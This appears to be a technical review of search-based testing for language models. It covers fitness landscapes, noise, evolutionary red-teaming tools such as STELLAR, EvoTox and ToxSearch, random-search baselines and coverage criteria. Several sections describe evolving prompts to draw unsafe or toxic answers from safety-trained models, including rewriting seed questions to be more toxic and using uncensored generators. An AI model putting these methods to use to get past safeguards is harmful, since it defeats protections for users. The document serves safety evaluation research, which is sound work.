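A tester can change f, change N or move the search to another part of X. Testability transformation changes f by restoring the distance that a flag hides. Vogl, Schweikl and Fraser (2021) tried this on complex Java classes in *Encoding the Certainty of Boolean Variables*. The landscapes of boolean branches changed substantially and the search did better on them, but such branches were much rarer than expected, so overall coverage barely changed. This casts some doubt on how much of the flatness comes from flags. Both landscape studies identified flags by a type of machine instruction that compares a number with zero, and ordinary arithmetic conditions produce that instruction too.

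Changing N means using different mutations. Larger mutations can move a search across a plateau where small ones would leave it stuck. Sahin and colleagues suggest this is why a more aggressive form of mutation improved EvoMaster. They also expect crossover to help little on a plateau.

The third option is to give the search a new starting point. Lemieux, Inala and colleagues, in *CODAMOSA*, built a tool in 2023 that gets its new starting points from a language model. One of their examples is a function that raises a version number, for instance from "1.2.2" to "1.2.3". A conventional search calls it with random strings, each of which causes an immediate error. The chance that a mutation turns such a string into a valid version number is almost zero, so the search is on a plateau. CodaMosa deals with this as follows:

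1. Run an ordinary guided search and count the iterations that bring no new coverage.
2. After more than 25 such iterations in a row, choose functions that the tests have covered poorly.
3. Ask Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, for tests of these functions. The tool makes ten requests each time.
4. Translate the answers into the search's own format, mutate them, and keep those that help.
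5. If none of them enters the population, double the number of idle iterations allowed before the next request.

Codex can generate a realistic version number, and mutation then tries variations such as an out-of-range position. In the module containing this function, the ordinary search covered 18% of the code, Codex alone covered 65%, and the two combined covered 92%.

Lemieux and colleagues tested the tool on 486 Python modules, with 16 ten-minute runs on each. Compared with the ordinary search, coverage was significantly higher on 173 modules, significantly lower on 10, and not significantly different on the other 303. Where it was lower, the main reason was that the tool spent an average of 413 of its 600 seconds waiting for Codex. Compared with Codex alone, coverage was significantly higher on 279 modules and lower on 4. Sampling Codex at a temperature of 0.8 instead of 0.2, which makes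 its answers more varied, increased coverage on 113 modules and reduced it on 9.

A tester could use the same method when a search for unsafe answers stalls, but the benefit may not carry over. Codex helped because it supplied ordinary, valid inputs, unlike random strings. A prompt search already works with ordinary text, and a safety-trained model handles ordinary requests best. The search would need new prompts that are unusual in ways that elicit unsafe answers, and a language model has no obvious advantage in guessing them.

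### What researchers have measured on prompts

*Characterizing Fitness Landscape Structures in Prompt Engineering* (Hintze, 2025) studied prompts that ask a model to find errors in statements, such as one that dates the Great Wall of China to the wrong dynasty. The test set had 100 cases in ten categories of error, such as spelling, logic and physics. One Llama 3.2 model looked for the errors, and a second compared its answers with the correct ones. A prompt's fitness was its accuracy over the test set.

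Hintze built two sets of prompts. The 1,024 prompts in the systematic set share one template and differ only in which of the ten categories they tell the model to watch for (2¹⁰ combinations). For the diversified set, an algorithm generated 1,000 variations and favoured those least similar to the ones it had kept. To measure similarity, Hintze converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computed the distance between embeddings. He then calculated how strongly the accuracies of pairs of prompts correlate at each distance.

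The systematic set had a smooth landscape, with the correlation highest for close neighbours and declining steadily with distance. In the diversified set, the correlation was low for close neighbours, peaked at a distance of about 0.3, and then declined. If this second pattern holds generally, slightly rewording a prompt reveals little about where to find better ones, so a search should take larger steps.

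He also ran random walks from the 50 worst prompts in each set, with a limit on step length. In the systematic set, steps of up to 0.063 were enough to raise the best accuracy on a walk from 0.46 to 0.61. In the diversified set, the best accuracy stayed near 0.09 with short steps and rose sharply, to about 0.54, only when the limit reached 0.4 to 0.5. Hintze concludes that small changes cannot escape local peaks. But no two prompts in the diversified set were closer than 0.102, so a walk with a lower limit could not move. The walks also accepted every move regardless of fitness, so a local peak could not have trapped them in the usual sense. The result may largely reflect how thinly the prompts were spread.

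In a second study, the landscape depended on the task. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) optimised prompts for DeepSeek-V3.1 and measured how far apart two prompts can be before their accuracies become unrelated. This distance was about four times as large for labelling financial terms as for translating financial formulas into code or operating everyday apps. The landscapes of the last two tasks were therefore more rugged, but they favoured different search methods, so ruggedness alone did not predict which method would do best.

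Both studies provide only indirect evidence about safety. They measure fitness as an average over many test cases, which smooths out odd answers, while a search for unsafe behaviour often scores a single answer to a single prompt. A request to find a spelling mistake also gives the model no reason to refuse, so neither landscape would contain the plateau that refusals create. Both studies define neighbours by embedding distance, but a search creates new prompts by mutation and may never produce some of those neighbours.

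Direct measurements of neutrality or autocorrelation on unsafe outputs seem to be rare, if they exist at all, but the searches could supply the data. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a version of *Rainbow Teaming*, a method for finding varied adversarial prompts, in which the fitness is the probability that the safety classifier Llama Guard assigns to the label "unsafe". A tester could compare this probability before and after each mutation. The comparison would be biased because a search chooses its parents and so visits some regions far more often than others. A fair measurement needs walks without selection, as in the software studies.

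### Neighbours depend on the paraphrasing model

When a language model mutates a prompt, the prompt's neighbours are the paraphrases that model tends to write, so the landscape depends on that model as well as on the system under test and the judge.

In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) measured how much this choice matters. They gave language models a small program that steers an agent around a grid, asked for a mutated version, and fed each result back in, 300 times, with no fitness function and no selection. They used programs rather than prompts, which made exact repeats easy to count.

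Across seven models and four wordings of the instruction, the number of distinct programs per chain ranged from 6 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 301 for GPT-5 Mini with reasoning, although each combination ran only once. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite produced an average of 269 distinct programs over 30 chains when asked for "exploratory modifications", but 44 when asked for a "slightly restructured" program. A conventional mutation operator, which replaces a random part of the program, produced about 270.

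Many chains ended up alternating between two programs. Gurkan and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same two-step cycles when a language model repeatedly paraphrases a text, so prompt searches probably face this problem too. These cycles can badly distort landscape measures. Suppose a walk of 1,000 steps alternates between one prompt that scores 0.2 and another that scores 0.6. Its neutrality volume is 1 and its autocorrelation is −0.999, so the landscape looks extremely jagged, although the walk visited only two prompts. If the model refuses both, the same walk makes the landscape look perfectly flat. A tester should therefore report how many distinct prompts a walk visited.

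### Noise that looks like ruggedness

The software studies could treat a test's fitness as fixed, but a prompt's score varies between runs. A change in score after a mutation may therefore not be caused by the mutation.

If every prompt in a region has a failure rate of 0.1, the landscape there is flat. But if the tester samples one answer per prompt and records only whether it is a failure, two neighbouring prompts will get different results with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Sampling noise alone therefore makes nearly one mutation in five appear to change the failure rate.

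Graded scores have the same problem. Let V be the variance of the true mean scores across prompts, and E the variance between runs of the same prompt. If the noise is independent from run to run, then for a long walk

observed autocorrelation ≈ true autocorrelation × V/(V + E)

With a true autocorrelation of 0.9, V = 0.01 and E = 0.04, the observed autocorrelation is 0.18, so a smooth landscape looks rugged. On a flat landscape, V is 0, so the observed autocorrelation is about 0. The neutrality volume is close to 1 because noisy graded scores rarely repeat exactly. The third imaginary walk, made of random numbers, has the same values.

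Noise, ruggedness and plateaus call for different remedies. A tester facing noise should sample more answers per prompt. On a rugged landscape, larger steps or new starting points may help. On a plateau, the tester should look for a better fitness function.

Hintze reports no repeated runs of the same prompt, so noise may explain some of the ruggedness he found. It probably does not explain the peak at intermediate distances, because such noise lowers the correlation by the same factor at every distance.

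One partial remedy is to count small changes as no change. *Diagnosing Optimizer-Landscape Interaction via Representation in Subset Selection Multitasking* (2026), a study of piano fingering, measures neutrality as the share of steps at which fitness changes by at most a tolerance ε. With ε = 0.1, four of the five steps in the walk 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.7, 0.7 are neutral. A tester could set ε to the usual difference in fitness between two runs of the same prompt. But a tolerance also hides gentle slopes. If every step raises the true score by 0.02, a tolerance of 0.1 makes the whole climb look flat.

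Zhu and colleagues used a semivariogram, a curve from geology that plots half the average squared difference between two prompts' scores against the distance between the prompts. In principle, the curve's value at distance zero estimates the noise, because without noise a prompt would always get the same score. But testers usually have to extrapolate to zero from prompts that are some way apart, and very fine ruggedness would raise the extrapolated value just as noise does.

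### An experiment to separate noise from ruggedness

Repeated runs of the same prompt can separate the two. The design below is a proposal built from standard statistical methods.

1. Fix the system under test, its sampling settings, the judge and the paraphrasing model.
2. Take a random walk of 100 prompts without selection, and continue past any repeats until all 100 are distinct.
3. Sample 20 answers to each prompt, in random order so that changes in the service over time do not line up with the walk.
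4. Split the answers to each prompt at random into two groups of ten. Let Aᵢ and Bᵢ be the average scores of the two groups for prompt i.
5. Compute the covariance of Aᵢ with Bᵢ, and of Aᵢ with the next prompt's Bᵢ₊₁.

Since the two groups contain different answers, a lucky answer in one has no effect on the other. The covariance of Aᵢ with Bᵢ therefore estimates V, the true variance between prompts, and noise cancels out of the ratio

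corrected autocorrelation = Cov(Aᵢ, Bᵢ₊₁) / Cov(Aᵢ, Bᵢ)

If the covariance in the denominator is indistinguishable from 0, the landscape is flat as far as the experiment can detect, and its apparent peaks are noise. If it is clearly above 0, a ratio near 1 indicates a smooth landscape and a ratio near 0 a rugged one. In the example above, the two covariances would be about 0.009 and 0.010, giving a corrected value of 0.9, compared with 0.18 from single runs.

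One walk would need 2,000 answers, so 30 walks, the number used in the software studies, would need 60,000. The landscape could be flat around prompts that the model firmly refuses and sloped around prompts that it partly answers, so some walks should start from each kind. Averaging over both kinds would hide any difference between them.

Repeated runs do not remove an error that the judge makes every time, such as giving a high score to any answer with alarming words. The tester could reduce this problem by scoring group A with one judge and group B with another, so that only differences that appear in both judges' scores contribute to the covariances. This works only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes.

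Finally, the tester should repeat the walks with a second paraphrasing model. If the corrected autocorrelation is low with one paraphraser and high with the other, the mutations are the obstacle, and changing the paraphraser would help the search more than improving the judge.

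## Evolving natural-language prompts and the comparison with random search

A search over prompts can vary a list of features that a generator model turns into a sentence, or it can have a language model rewrite the sentence itself. This choice determines what mutation and crossover can do, how much one step changes the prompt, and how many of the new prompts are usable. It also determines what random search must sample from for a fair comparison.

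### STELLAR: searching over features

STELLAR, the tool that Sorokin and colleagues tested on in-car assistants and on the safety of language models, uses features of three kinds.

| Kind of feature | Navigation requests | Safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Venue, cuisine, price, rating, payment, parking | One of 13 categories of unsafe request |
| Style | Politeness, slang, anthropomorphism, implicitness | Politeness, slang, anthropomorphism, persuasion, some further styles |
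| Perturbation | Deleted words, filler words, words replaced by others that sound alike | The same, plus errors in single characters |

An implicit navigation request describes the venue without naming it. The perturbations imitate real speech and speech recognition errors.

1. Draw 20 feature lists at random. One might be: café, Italian, rated 4, with parking, polite, no slang, one filler word.
2. Apply rules that remove impossible combinations. If the venue were a car repair shop, for example, a rule would delete the cuisine.
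3. Insert the features into an instruction for the generator model, GPT-4o-mini, together with ten example requests. The instruction allows at most 12 words. The result might be "Um, could you please find an Italian café with parking, rated 4?"
4. Send the sentence to the assistant and score the reply.
5. Choose parents by tournament, apply crossover and mutation to their feature lists, and put the offspring through steps 2 to 4.
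6. Remove near-duplicates, keep the 20 best tests as the next population, and store all tests in an archive.
7. Return to step 5 until three hours have passed, then apply the oracle to the whole archive.

Suppose the assistant finds an Italian café rated 4 that has no parking. The venue score is the weighted share of constraints that the venue meets, with a weight of 2 for venue type and 1 for everything else. The café scores (2 + 1 + 1 + 0)/5 = 0.8, above the failure threshold of 0.75. An Italian restaurant that met every constraint except venue type would score 3/5 = 0.6 and count as a failure.

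The text of the reply gets a separate score,

f₁ = 0.55R + 0.30D + 0.15P

where R is relevance, D is brevity and P is whether the reply offers a next step. Sorokin and colleagues derived the weights from ratings by ten BMW participants. Each criterion has three levels. If these count as 1, 0.5 and 0, a relevant but very wordy reply that offers directions scores 0.55 + 0 + 0.15 = 0.70. It is therefore a failure even if the café is perfect, so the failure counts for navigation include some fairly mild faults.

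The tool ranks tests on both scores at once using NSGA-II, a standard algorithm for several objectives. One test dominates another if it is at least as close to failure on both scores and closer on at least one. Suppose three tests have text and venue scores of (0.90, 0.60), (0.70, 0.80) and (0.95, 0.85). Lower is closer to failure, so the first two dominate the third, but neither dominates the other. NSGA-II gives priority to undominated tests and, among tests of equal rank, to those whose scores lie furthest from the others'. The safety study has only one score, so there the procedure amounts to sorting by that score.

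### Mutation and crossover on features

STELLAR's crossover and mutation operators depend on whether a feature's values have a natural order. Ratings have one, so STELLAR combines them numerically, and the offspring's values usually lie near those of the parents. This would not work for types of venue, which have no natural order. If a hospital is coded as 0, a bar as 1 and a restaurant as 2, the average of a hospital and a restaurant would be a bar. For such features, crossover swaps whole values and mutation draws a new value at random.

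Each of the 13 navigation features mutates with probability 0.07, so a mutation changes 0.9 features on average and leaves the feature list untouched 39% of the time. The sentence can change much more than the list, because the generator writes a new one from the list. If "polite" becomes "neutral", the example above might turn into "Italian café, parking, 4 stars, um, nearby". The tool also picks half of the example requests by their similarity to the feature list, so changing a feature can change which examples it picks.

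STELLAR also removes any sentence whose embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.8 to that of another sentence, which stops the search from counting the same failure many times. But a prompt one small step away from a promising parent is likely to be very similar to it, so the rule may remove the neighbours that a local search would try first.

### Rewriting free text: EvoTox and ToxSearch

Corbo, Bancale and colleagues (2025), in *How Toxic Can You Get?*, built a tool called EvoTox that works directly on sentences. It uses mutation only, because they saw no natural way to recombine two prompts into a meaningful one. The algorithm keeps a single prompt at a time:

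1. Draw a seed question from HarmfulQA, a dataset of about 1,900 questions that could lead to harmful answers.
2. Ask a second language model, the prompt generator, for five rewritten versions. Each request names a different direction, such as more insulting.
3. Send the five versions to the system under test and score each answer with Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier. The fitness is the highest of six category scores, each between 0 and 1.
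4. If the best version scores at least as high as the current prompt, it takes that prompt's place.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for ten generations, which makes 50 tests.

Corbo and colleagues also tried giving the prompt generator more information. Including the current score made no significant difference. Also including the last five rewrites made the results significantly worse, perhaps because the long context distracted the model.

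*ToxSearch* has ten mutation operators and two crossover operators, all for free text. In the request "Find an Italian café with parking", synonym replacement might change "Find" to "Locate", and negation might change "with" to "without". Back-translation translates the request into Hindi and back into English. One crossover operator joins related sentences from two prompts, and the other asks the language model to combine their ideas. Combining the café request with "Find a quiet museum" might give "Find a museum with an Italian café".

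As the negation example shows, a small edit to a prompt can greatly change the request. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, point out that prompts with similar wording can ask for contradictory things, while prompts with different wording can be equivalent. Operators meant to preserve meaning sometimes change it. In *ToxSearch*, for example, back-translation turned a parent prompt asking whether game theory can help someone "avoid being manipulated in a business deal" into a question about cheating on an agreement.

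The prompt generators' instructions probably contributed to that drift. The generator in *ToxSearch* was given instructions designed for adversarial prompts, and the one in EvoTox was told to make each question more toxic. Rewriting can therefore push prompts towards failure even without fitness scores, which matters for the choice of baseline.

### Valid and realistic prompts

Two experts reviewed 50 of STELLAR's navigation requests and found 93.5% valid on average. With so few requests, the true share could plausibly be from the low 80s to the high 90s. Sorokin and colleagues later reported 96% for car-control requests. They give no validity figure for the safety tests, which used a different generator, Dolphin 3.

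In *ToxSearch*, the share of invalid prompts depended heavily on the operator. A prompt counted as invalid if the generator refused to write it, produced something other than a question, or ignored the instruction. The next table shows nine of the twelve operators. An elite prompt scores at least 70% of the best score so far.

| Operator | Invalid (%) | Became elite (%) | Mean change in score from parent |
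|---|---|---|---|
| Joining related sentences (crossover) | 0.0 | 2.0 | −0.06 |
| Antonym replacement | 4.8 | 6.3 | −0.06 |
| Synonym replacement | 12.6 | 5.9 | −0.06 |
| Negation | 18.4 | 4.5 | −0.07 |
| Back-translation | 20.1 | 4.4 | −0.08 |
| Paraphrasing | 40.2 | 3.0 | −0.07 |
| Rewriting with the ten best prompts as examples | 44.0 | 8.3 | −0.18 |
| Typing errors | 53.6 | 3.0 | −0.07 |
| Fusing two prompts (crossover) | 55.7 | 2.1 | −0.06 |

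Replacing single words wasted few attempts, but freer rewriting often failed because the generator, a safety-trained Llama 3.1 8B, refused. Joining sentences never produced an invalid prompt, but about 77% of the outputs duplicated existing ones, judging by the reported rates. These figures are not directly comparable with STELLAR's, because its experts judged finished requests for a harmless task.

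Offspring scored lower than their parents on average with every operator, but the mutations may still have been useful. For synonym replacement, the changes in score had a standard deviation of 0.12, so if they were normally distributed, about 31% of the offspring scored higher than their parent. Part of the average drop may also be unrelated to the mutations. *ToxSearch* scored each prompt on a single answer, and some parents were selected because that answer was unusually toxic.

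A valid prompt can still be one that no real user would write. Corbo and colleagues asked 50 people to compare the fluency of pairs of prompts on a scale from −1 to 1. They rated EvoTox's prompts much more fluent than jailbreak templates (0.50) and slightly less fluent than the seed questions (−0.14), though they barely agreed with one another on the comparison with the seeds. Fluency is also weak evidence that a real user would ask the question.

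Searching over features gives the tester more control over realism than searching over free text. Sorokin and colleagues chose the style features after looking at how drivers speak to the system. However, the search can only find failures that depend on the listed features or that the generator happens to trigger. A search that rewrites free text doesn't have this limit, but it can drift into prompts that no user would type.

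### Random search as a baseline

If a share θ of the inputs cause failures, N random tests contain Nθ failures on average, and the probability of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − θ)^N

With θ = 0.02 and N = 1,000, random search finds about 20 failures and almost never finds none. A tool that reports 20 failures in 1,000 tests may therefore have gained nothing from its fitness function. Random search also needs no tuning, and its tests can all run in parallel because none depends on another's result.

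Guided search is harder to speed up than random search. In *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) ran ToxSearch-S, an extended version of their tool, with a budget of 1,000 tests. The median run took 12.8 hours on one worker and 4.0 hours on four. A tester who spends that long on a guided search should know how much of the result random sampling would have produced.

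Comparing guided search with random search isolates the effect of guidance only if both draw from the same space. In a feature space, random search must pass random feature combinations through the same generator, constraints, oracle and duplicate filter as guided search. In free text, it must use prompts from the same rewriting model, chosen without regard to their scores.

The budgets must also match, either in number of tests or in time. EvoTox and its random baseline both ran 50 tests, but EvoTox took 22% to 35% longer on average, depending on the model under test, because it also had to write the prompts. Random search could have run roughly 61 to 67 tests in the same time. STELLAR fixes the time instead. This includes the time spent generating prompts, but the number of tests then depends on how busy a cloud service is. Sorokin and colleagues repeated whole runs when the service was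 much slower than expected. Reporting both the number of tests and the time avoids having to choose between them.

Finally, both methods need repeated runs. A guided run can do well because its first population happened to contain a good prompt. Many of the 1,000 tests in that run descend from the same few parents, so they are not independent, and the methods should be compared by run rather than by test.

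### The Mann-Whitney test and the Vargha-Delaney effect size

The Mann-Whitney test asks whether one method's runs tend to rank above the other's. It uses only the order of the results, so it doesn't assume that they follow a normal distribution. The Vargha-Delaney effect size measures how strong the tendency is. For m runs of method A and n runs of method B,

Â = (pairs in which A is higher + half the tied pairs)/(m × n)

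A value of 0.5 means neither method tends to do better, and 1 means every run of A beat every run of B. Corbo and colleagues call 0.56 small, 0.64 medium and 0.71 large.

Suppose six guided runs find 64, 71, 85, 98, 110 and 122 failures, and six random runs find 17, 19, 22, 25, 30 and 66. The guided run is higher in 35 of the 36 pairs, so Â = 0.97. The exact two-sided p-value is 0.004, below the usual threshold of 0.05. With only three runs per method, the smallest possible p-value is 0.1, so the difference could not reach significance even if every guided run found more failures than every random run.

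The effect size Â does not show how many more failures guided search finds than random search. If every guided run found 91 failures and every random run found 90, Â would still be 1, so a report should give the counts as well.

### What the comparisons found

The four studies differ in how well they isolate the effect of guidance.

| Study | Budget per run | Runs per method | Baseline without guidance |
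|---|---|---|---|
| STELLAR, safety tests | 2 hours, about 1,000 tests | 6 | Random feature combinations, same generator |
| EvoTox | 50 tests | 100 | Seed questions, not rewritten |
| *ToxSearch* | 50 generations | 10 | None |
| ToxSearch-S | 1,000 tests | 7 | None |

STELLAR provides the cleanest comparison. In the safety study, Sorokin and colleagues tested six models and compared their tool with three baselines: random search, a method that covers combinations of four features at a time, and the earlier safety-testing tool ASTRAL. On average, the share of tests that failed was 2.2 times as high with STELLAR as with the best baseline. STELLAR's failure rate ranged from 27% on GPT-5-Chat to 80% on Mistral 7B. For navigation, the failure rate was 2.5 times as high on average. All the differences were statistically significant, with large effect sizes.

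In the follow-up study, Sorokin and colleagues repeated the safety tests on a set of mostly newer models, with about 900 tests per run. The table gives the average number of failures over six runs. The last column is approximate because it divides the random-search count by 900.

| Model | STELLAR | Random search | Ratio | Failures per random test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 155.3 | 20.8 | 7.5 | 2.3% |
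| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90.5 | 21.0 | 4.3 | 2.3% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 98.7 | 50.7 | 1.9 | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 216.2 | 77.0 | 2.8 | 8.6% |
| Qwen 3-8B | 269.2 | 96.3 | 2.8 | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2-16B | 412.3 | 198.0 | 2.1 | 22.0% |

Guidance clearly helped on these models, but the exact ratios are less certain because the number of failures varied a lot between guided runs. On GPT-OSS-120B, for instance, the standard deviation was 65.

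In tests of BMW's industrial prototype for car control with three language models, guided search found significantly more failures than unguided testing only with GPT-4o. With GPT-5, random search found about 32 failures per run, while two variants of guided search that also reward diversity found 31 and 29. The paper does not explain why the results differed between models.

EvoTox reports the largest effect sizes. Corbo and colleagues tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 13B and compared the highest toxicity score in each run. The effect size Â was 0.99 or 1.00 against random search in every configuration, and ranged from 0.85 to 0.99 against jailbreak templates. Psychologists and psychotherapists confirmed that the classifier was not simply mistaken. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the toxicity of answers to the evolved prompts at 4.5 on average, compared with 1.6 for answers to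 the original seeds.

The random baseline drew 50 seed questions and left them unchanged. EvoTox rewrote the questions to be more toxic and used the scores to choose among the rewrites, so the effect size of 1.00 could come largely from the rewriting. A baseline that used the same generator to produce 50 rewrites and ignored the scores would separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of selection. An uncensored version of Vicuna did better as the generator than the ordinary version, with an effect size of 0.66.

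*ToxSearch* compares its operators with one another but has no random baseline. It used Llama 3.1 8B both as the prompt generator and as the system under test, and started every run from the same 100 questions. The ten runs produced 437 distinct elite prompts with an average toxicity score of 0.34 and a maximum of 0.60. On six other models, the average score of these prompts was 30% to 54% lower.

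In later work on ToxSearch-S, Shelar and Desell found no significant difference in the highest toxicity score between ToxSearch, ToxSearch-S and RainbowPlus. With only seven runs each, this doesn't show that the methods are equally good. All three use scores to guide the search, so the comparison cannot show whether guidance helped.

### From common failures to rare ones

The safety results for STELLAR come from settings where failures are common. Even on the two most resistant models in the follow-up study, about one random test in 43 produced a failure. At that rate, the first population of 20 random prompts has about a 37% chance of containing at least one failure. On DeepSeek-V2-16B the chance is 99%. The search can therefore start from known failures and look for more prompts with similar features.

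If only one prompt in 100,000 causes a failure, the first population has a 0.02% chance of containing one. Without one, the search has only non-failing answers to guide it, and most of these are refusals, which a judge can hardly rank. STELLAR's advantage at finding more failures once some are known is therefore weak evidence that it could find the first one.

The search space in the safety study was also small, with 8 features and about 5,600 combinations. The generator ran with sampling turned off (temperature 0), so each combination should give nearly the same prompt every time. At the speed of the original study, testing every combination once would take about 11 hours, and the six runs of a single method contained more tests than there are combinations. The paper nevertheless calls full coverage of this feature space infeasible. If only one combination caused a failure, the failure rate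 would be 1 in 5,600, and a test of 1,000 different random combinations would have an 18% chance of including it. A tester who has time for six runs could test every combination instead and would not need a search algorithm.

The follow-up results hint that guidance helps more when failures are rarer, since the two models with the lowest random failure rates had the highest ratios, 4.3 and 7.5. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because if 22% of random tests fail, no method can do more than about 4.5 times as well, whereas at 2.3% the limit is about 43. The car-control prototype with GPT-5 does not fit this pattern, as about 3.5% of random tests failed there and guidance brought no significant gain. All these failure rates are also thousands of times higher than 1 in 100,000.

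Sorokin and colleagues also argue, on different grounds, that STELLAR finds uncommon failures. They showed the failures of the industrial navigation system to an expert with seven years of experience in testing, who recognised most of the types but had not seen two of them in earlier tests. In one, a small error in the request led the assistant to misread a place name, and in the other, the assistant showed the user technical output. STELLAR found 83% of all the failures of the first type and 60% of the second. Its median share over all nine types was 79%, so it was not especially good at finding the two new ones. A failure that is new to a tester also may not be improbable, because earlier tests may not have included misspelt or misheard words.

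### An experiment on rare failures

A direct test, proposed here, would vary the failure rate and measure how long each method takes to find its first failure.

1. Choose a feature space with millions of combinations, such as the one for navigation, and plant a fault in the assistant that only certain combinations trigger.
2. Make four versions of the fault, with rates of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.
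3. Start every run from a population that contains no failures.
4. Run the guided search, and also a control that is identical except that it shuffles the fitness scores among the tests in each generation.
5. Record the number of tests until the first failure that recurs on new samples and that a second judge confirms.
6. Compare the methods with the Mann-Whitney test, treating runs that find nothing as tied for last place.

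The control with shuffled scores keeps the same mutations, crossover and duplicate filter, so any difference from the guided search must come from the information in the scores. Random search hardly needs to be run, because its performance can be calculated from the failure rate θ. It finds its first failure after a median of ln 2/θ tests and needs about 3/θ tests for a 95% chance of finding one. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, these are about 6,900 and 30,000 tests, and 30,000 tests take 60 hours at STELLAR's speed.

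Planted faults have a weakness as a test because the experimenter also decides how easy they are to find. Suppose a fault requires particular values of five features, each with five possible values, so that 1 in 3,125 combinations triggers it. If every correct value makes the answer slightly worse, a search that changes one feature at a time needs at most 20 further tests. If the answer stays perfect until all five values are right, the scores can't guide the search, and random search needs 3,125 tests on average. An experiment could therefore show a huge benefit from guided search or none, depending on which kind of fault its designers chose.

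Natural failures avoid this problem, and the safety space is small enough to test in full. A tester could run all 5,600 combinations five times each, which would take about 56 hours at STELLAR's speed, and store the answers and scores. The tester could then tighten the oracle until only a handful of combinations count as failures. This would give a failure rate near 1 in 1,000, with whatever gradient the model and judge really provide. Guided search, random search and the shuffled control could each run thousands of times on the stored answers without new queries. The failure rate could not go below 1 in 5,600, but the experiment would show whether the advantage of guidance grows or disappears as failures become rarer.

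## Coverage criteria: what it would mean to have tested enough

When a search finds no failure, the system may be safe, or the search may have missed the inputs that cause failures. Coverage criteria address this doubt for ordinary software by measuring what share of a program's parts the tests exercised. The third premise of the argument for transfer is that testers can also measure how thoroughly they have tested a language model.

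### Statement coverage, branch coverage and mutation score

This function sets the price of a museum ticket:

```
def ticket_price(age):
    price = 10
    if age < 18:
        price = 5
    return price
```

Statement coverage is the share of executable statements that the tests run. A single test with age 10 runs all four statements in the function, so statement coverage is 100%. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that the tests produce. The condition `age < 18` can be true or false, and age 10 makes it true, so branch coverage is 50%. A second test with age 40 raises branch coverage to 100%.

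The mutation score measures whether the tests detect small errors. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. These copies are called mutants, and a test that fails on a mutant "kills" it. Suppose the two tests check that a 10-year-old pays 5 and a 40-year-old pays 10.

| Original code | Mutant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `age < 18` | `age > 18` | Killed |
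| `price = 5` | `price = 6` | Killed |
| `price = 10` | `price = 11` | Killed |
| `age < 18` | `age <= 18` | Survives, because only 18-year-olds pay a different price |
| `age < 18` | `age <= 17` | Equivalent to the original for whole-number ages |

No test can kill an equivalent mutant, so the score leaves it out:

mutation score = mutants killed / mutants that are not equivalent = 3/4

A third test, which checks that an 18-year-old pays 10, raises the score to 1.

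### From high coverage to adequate testing

Suppose the tests have high coverage and all of them pass. To conclude that few faults remain, a tester needs three further premises:

1. The list is complete. Every fault lies in some part that the criterion lists.
2. Exercising a faulty part usually produces a wrong output.
3. The oracle recognises the wrong output.

Each premise can fail even for the ticket function. If the museum also meant to halve the price for visitors over 65, the fault is a missing line. A criterion computed from the code can't include a line that nobody wrote, so the three tests above would score 100% on every measure and miss the fault. If the programmer had typed `<=` instead of `<`, tests with ages 10 and 40 would run the faulty condition, take both branches and pass. Tests that call the function but never check the price would reach full coverage without detecting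 a wrong one. The mutation score is the strictest of the three measures because it would reveal the last two problems.

Low coverage is much stronger evidence of inadequate testing than high coverage is of adequate testing, because a test cannot reveal a fault in code that it never runs. Gaps in coverage reliably identify untested code.

### Whether coverage predicts fault detection

Test suites with higher coverage find more faults, but they also tend to contain more tests, and more tests find more faults anyway. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tried to separate the two effects on five Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They drew 31,000 random subsets of the programs' own tests, in fixed sizes of 3, 10, 30 and so on up to 3,000, and compared each subset's coverage with how many mutants it killed.

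The next table gives the results for statement coverage when size is ignored. Kendall's τ is 1 if coverage and effectiveness rank the subsets in the same order, 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. The last column counts only mutants in code that the subset ran, so it measures how thoroughly the tests check the code they reach.

| Program | τ with share of all mutants killed | τ with share of reached mutants killed |
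|---|---|---|
| Apache POI | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Closure | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| HSQLDB | 0.81 | −0.35 |
| JFreeChart | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Joda Time | 0.85 | 0.80 |

When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only subsets of the same size, the correlations always fell. On Joda Time they dropped to about zero. On Apache POI, the correlation with all mutants killed fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size and the type of coverage, still high enough to be useful. Stricter criteria did no better than simple ones, since statement and branch coverage ranked the subsets in nearly the same order. They concluded that coverage helps to find under-tested code but is a poor target for quality.

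Their random subsets rarely reached very high coverage, so they provide little evidence about that range. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) summarises a study by Chekam and colleagues in which fault detection rose markedly only once coverage was high.

Holmes later co-wrote a more basic objection. In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) argue that researchers should not hold the number of tests fixed at all. Developers don't aim to write exactly 100 tests, and they don't pick tests at random. Size and coverage also rise together, so fixing one removes much of the variation in the other. Suppose every random set of 100 tests covers between 70% and 72% of a program. Coverage can then predict very little about which sets find more faults, even if it was a useful guide while the developers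 were working up to 70%.

They also point out a statistical limit in studies that measure whether a test set detects one particular fault. The correlation between a yes-or-no result and a normally distributed variable cannot exceed about 0.8. If 90% of the test sets detect the fault, the limit falls to 0.58, so even a perfect relationship would look moderate. Detection rates this high are easy to reach. In their data, 23 of the 6,068 available tests detect one fault, and a random tenth of the tests includes at least one of those 23 with probability 0.91. The limit affects later studies of single real faults more than it affects Inozemtseva and Holmes, who counted many mutants and used a rank correlation.

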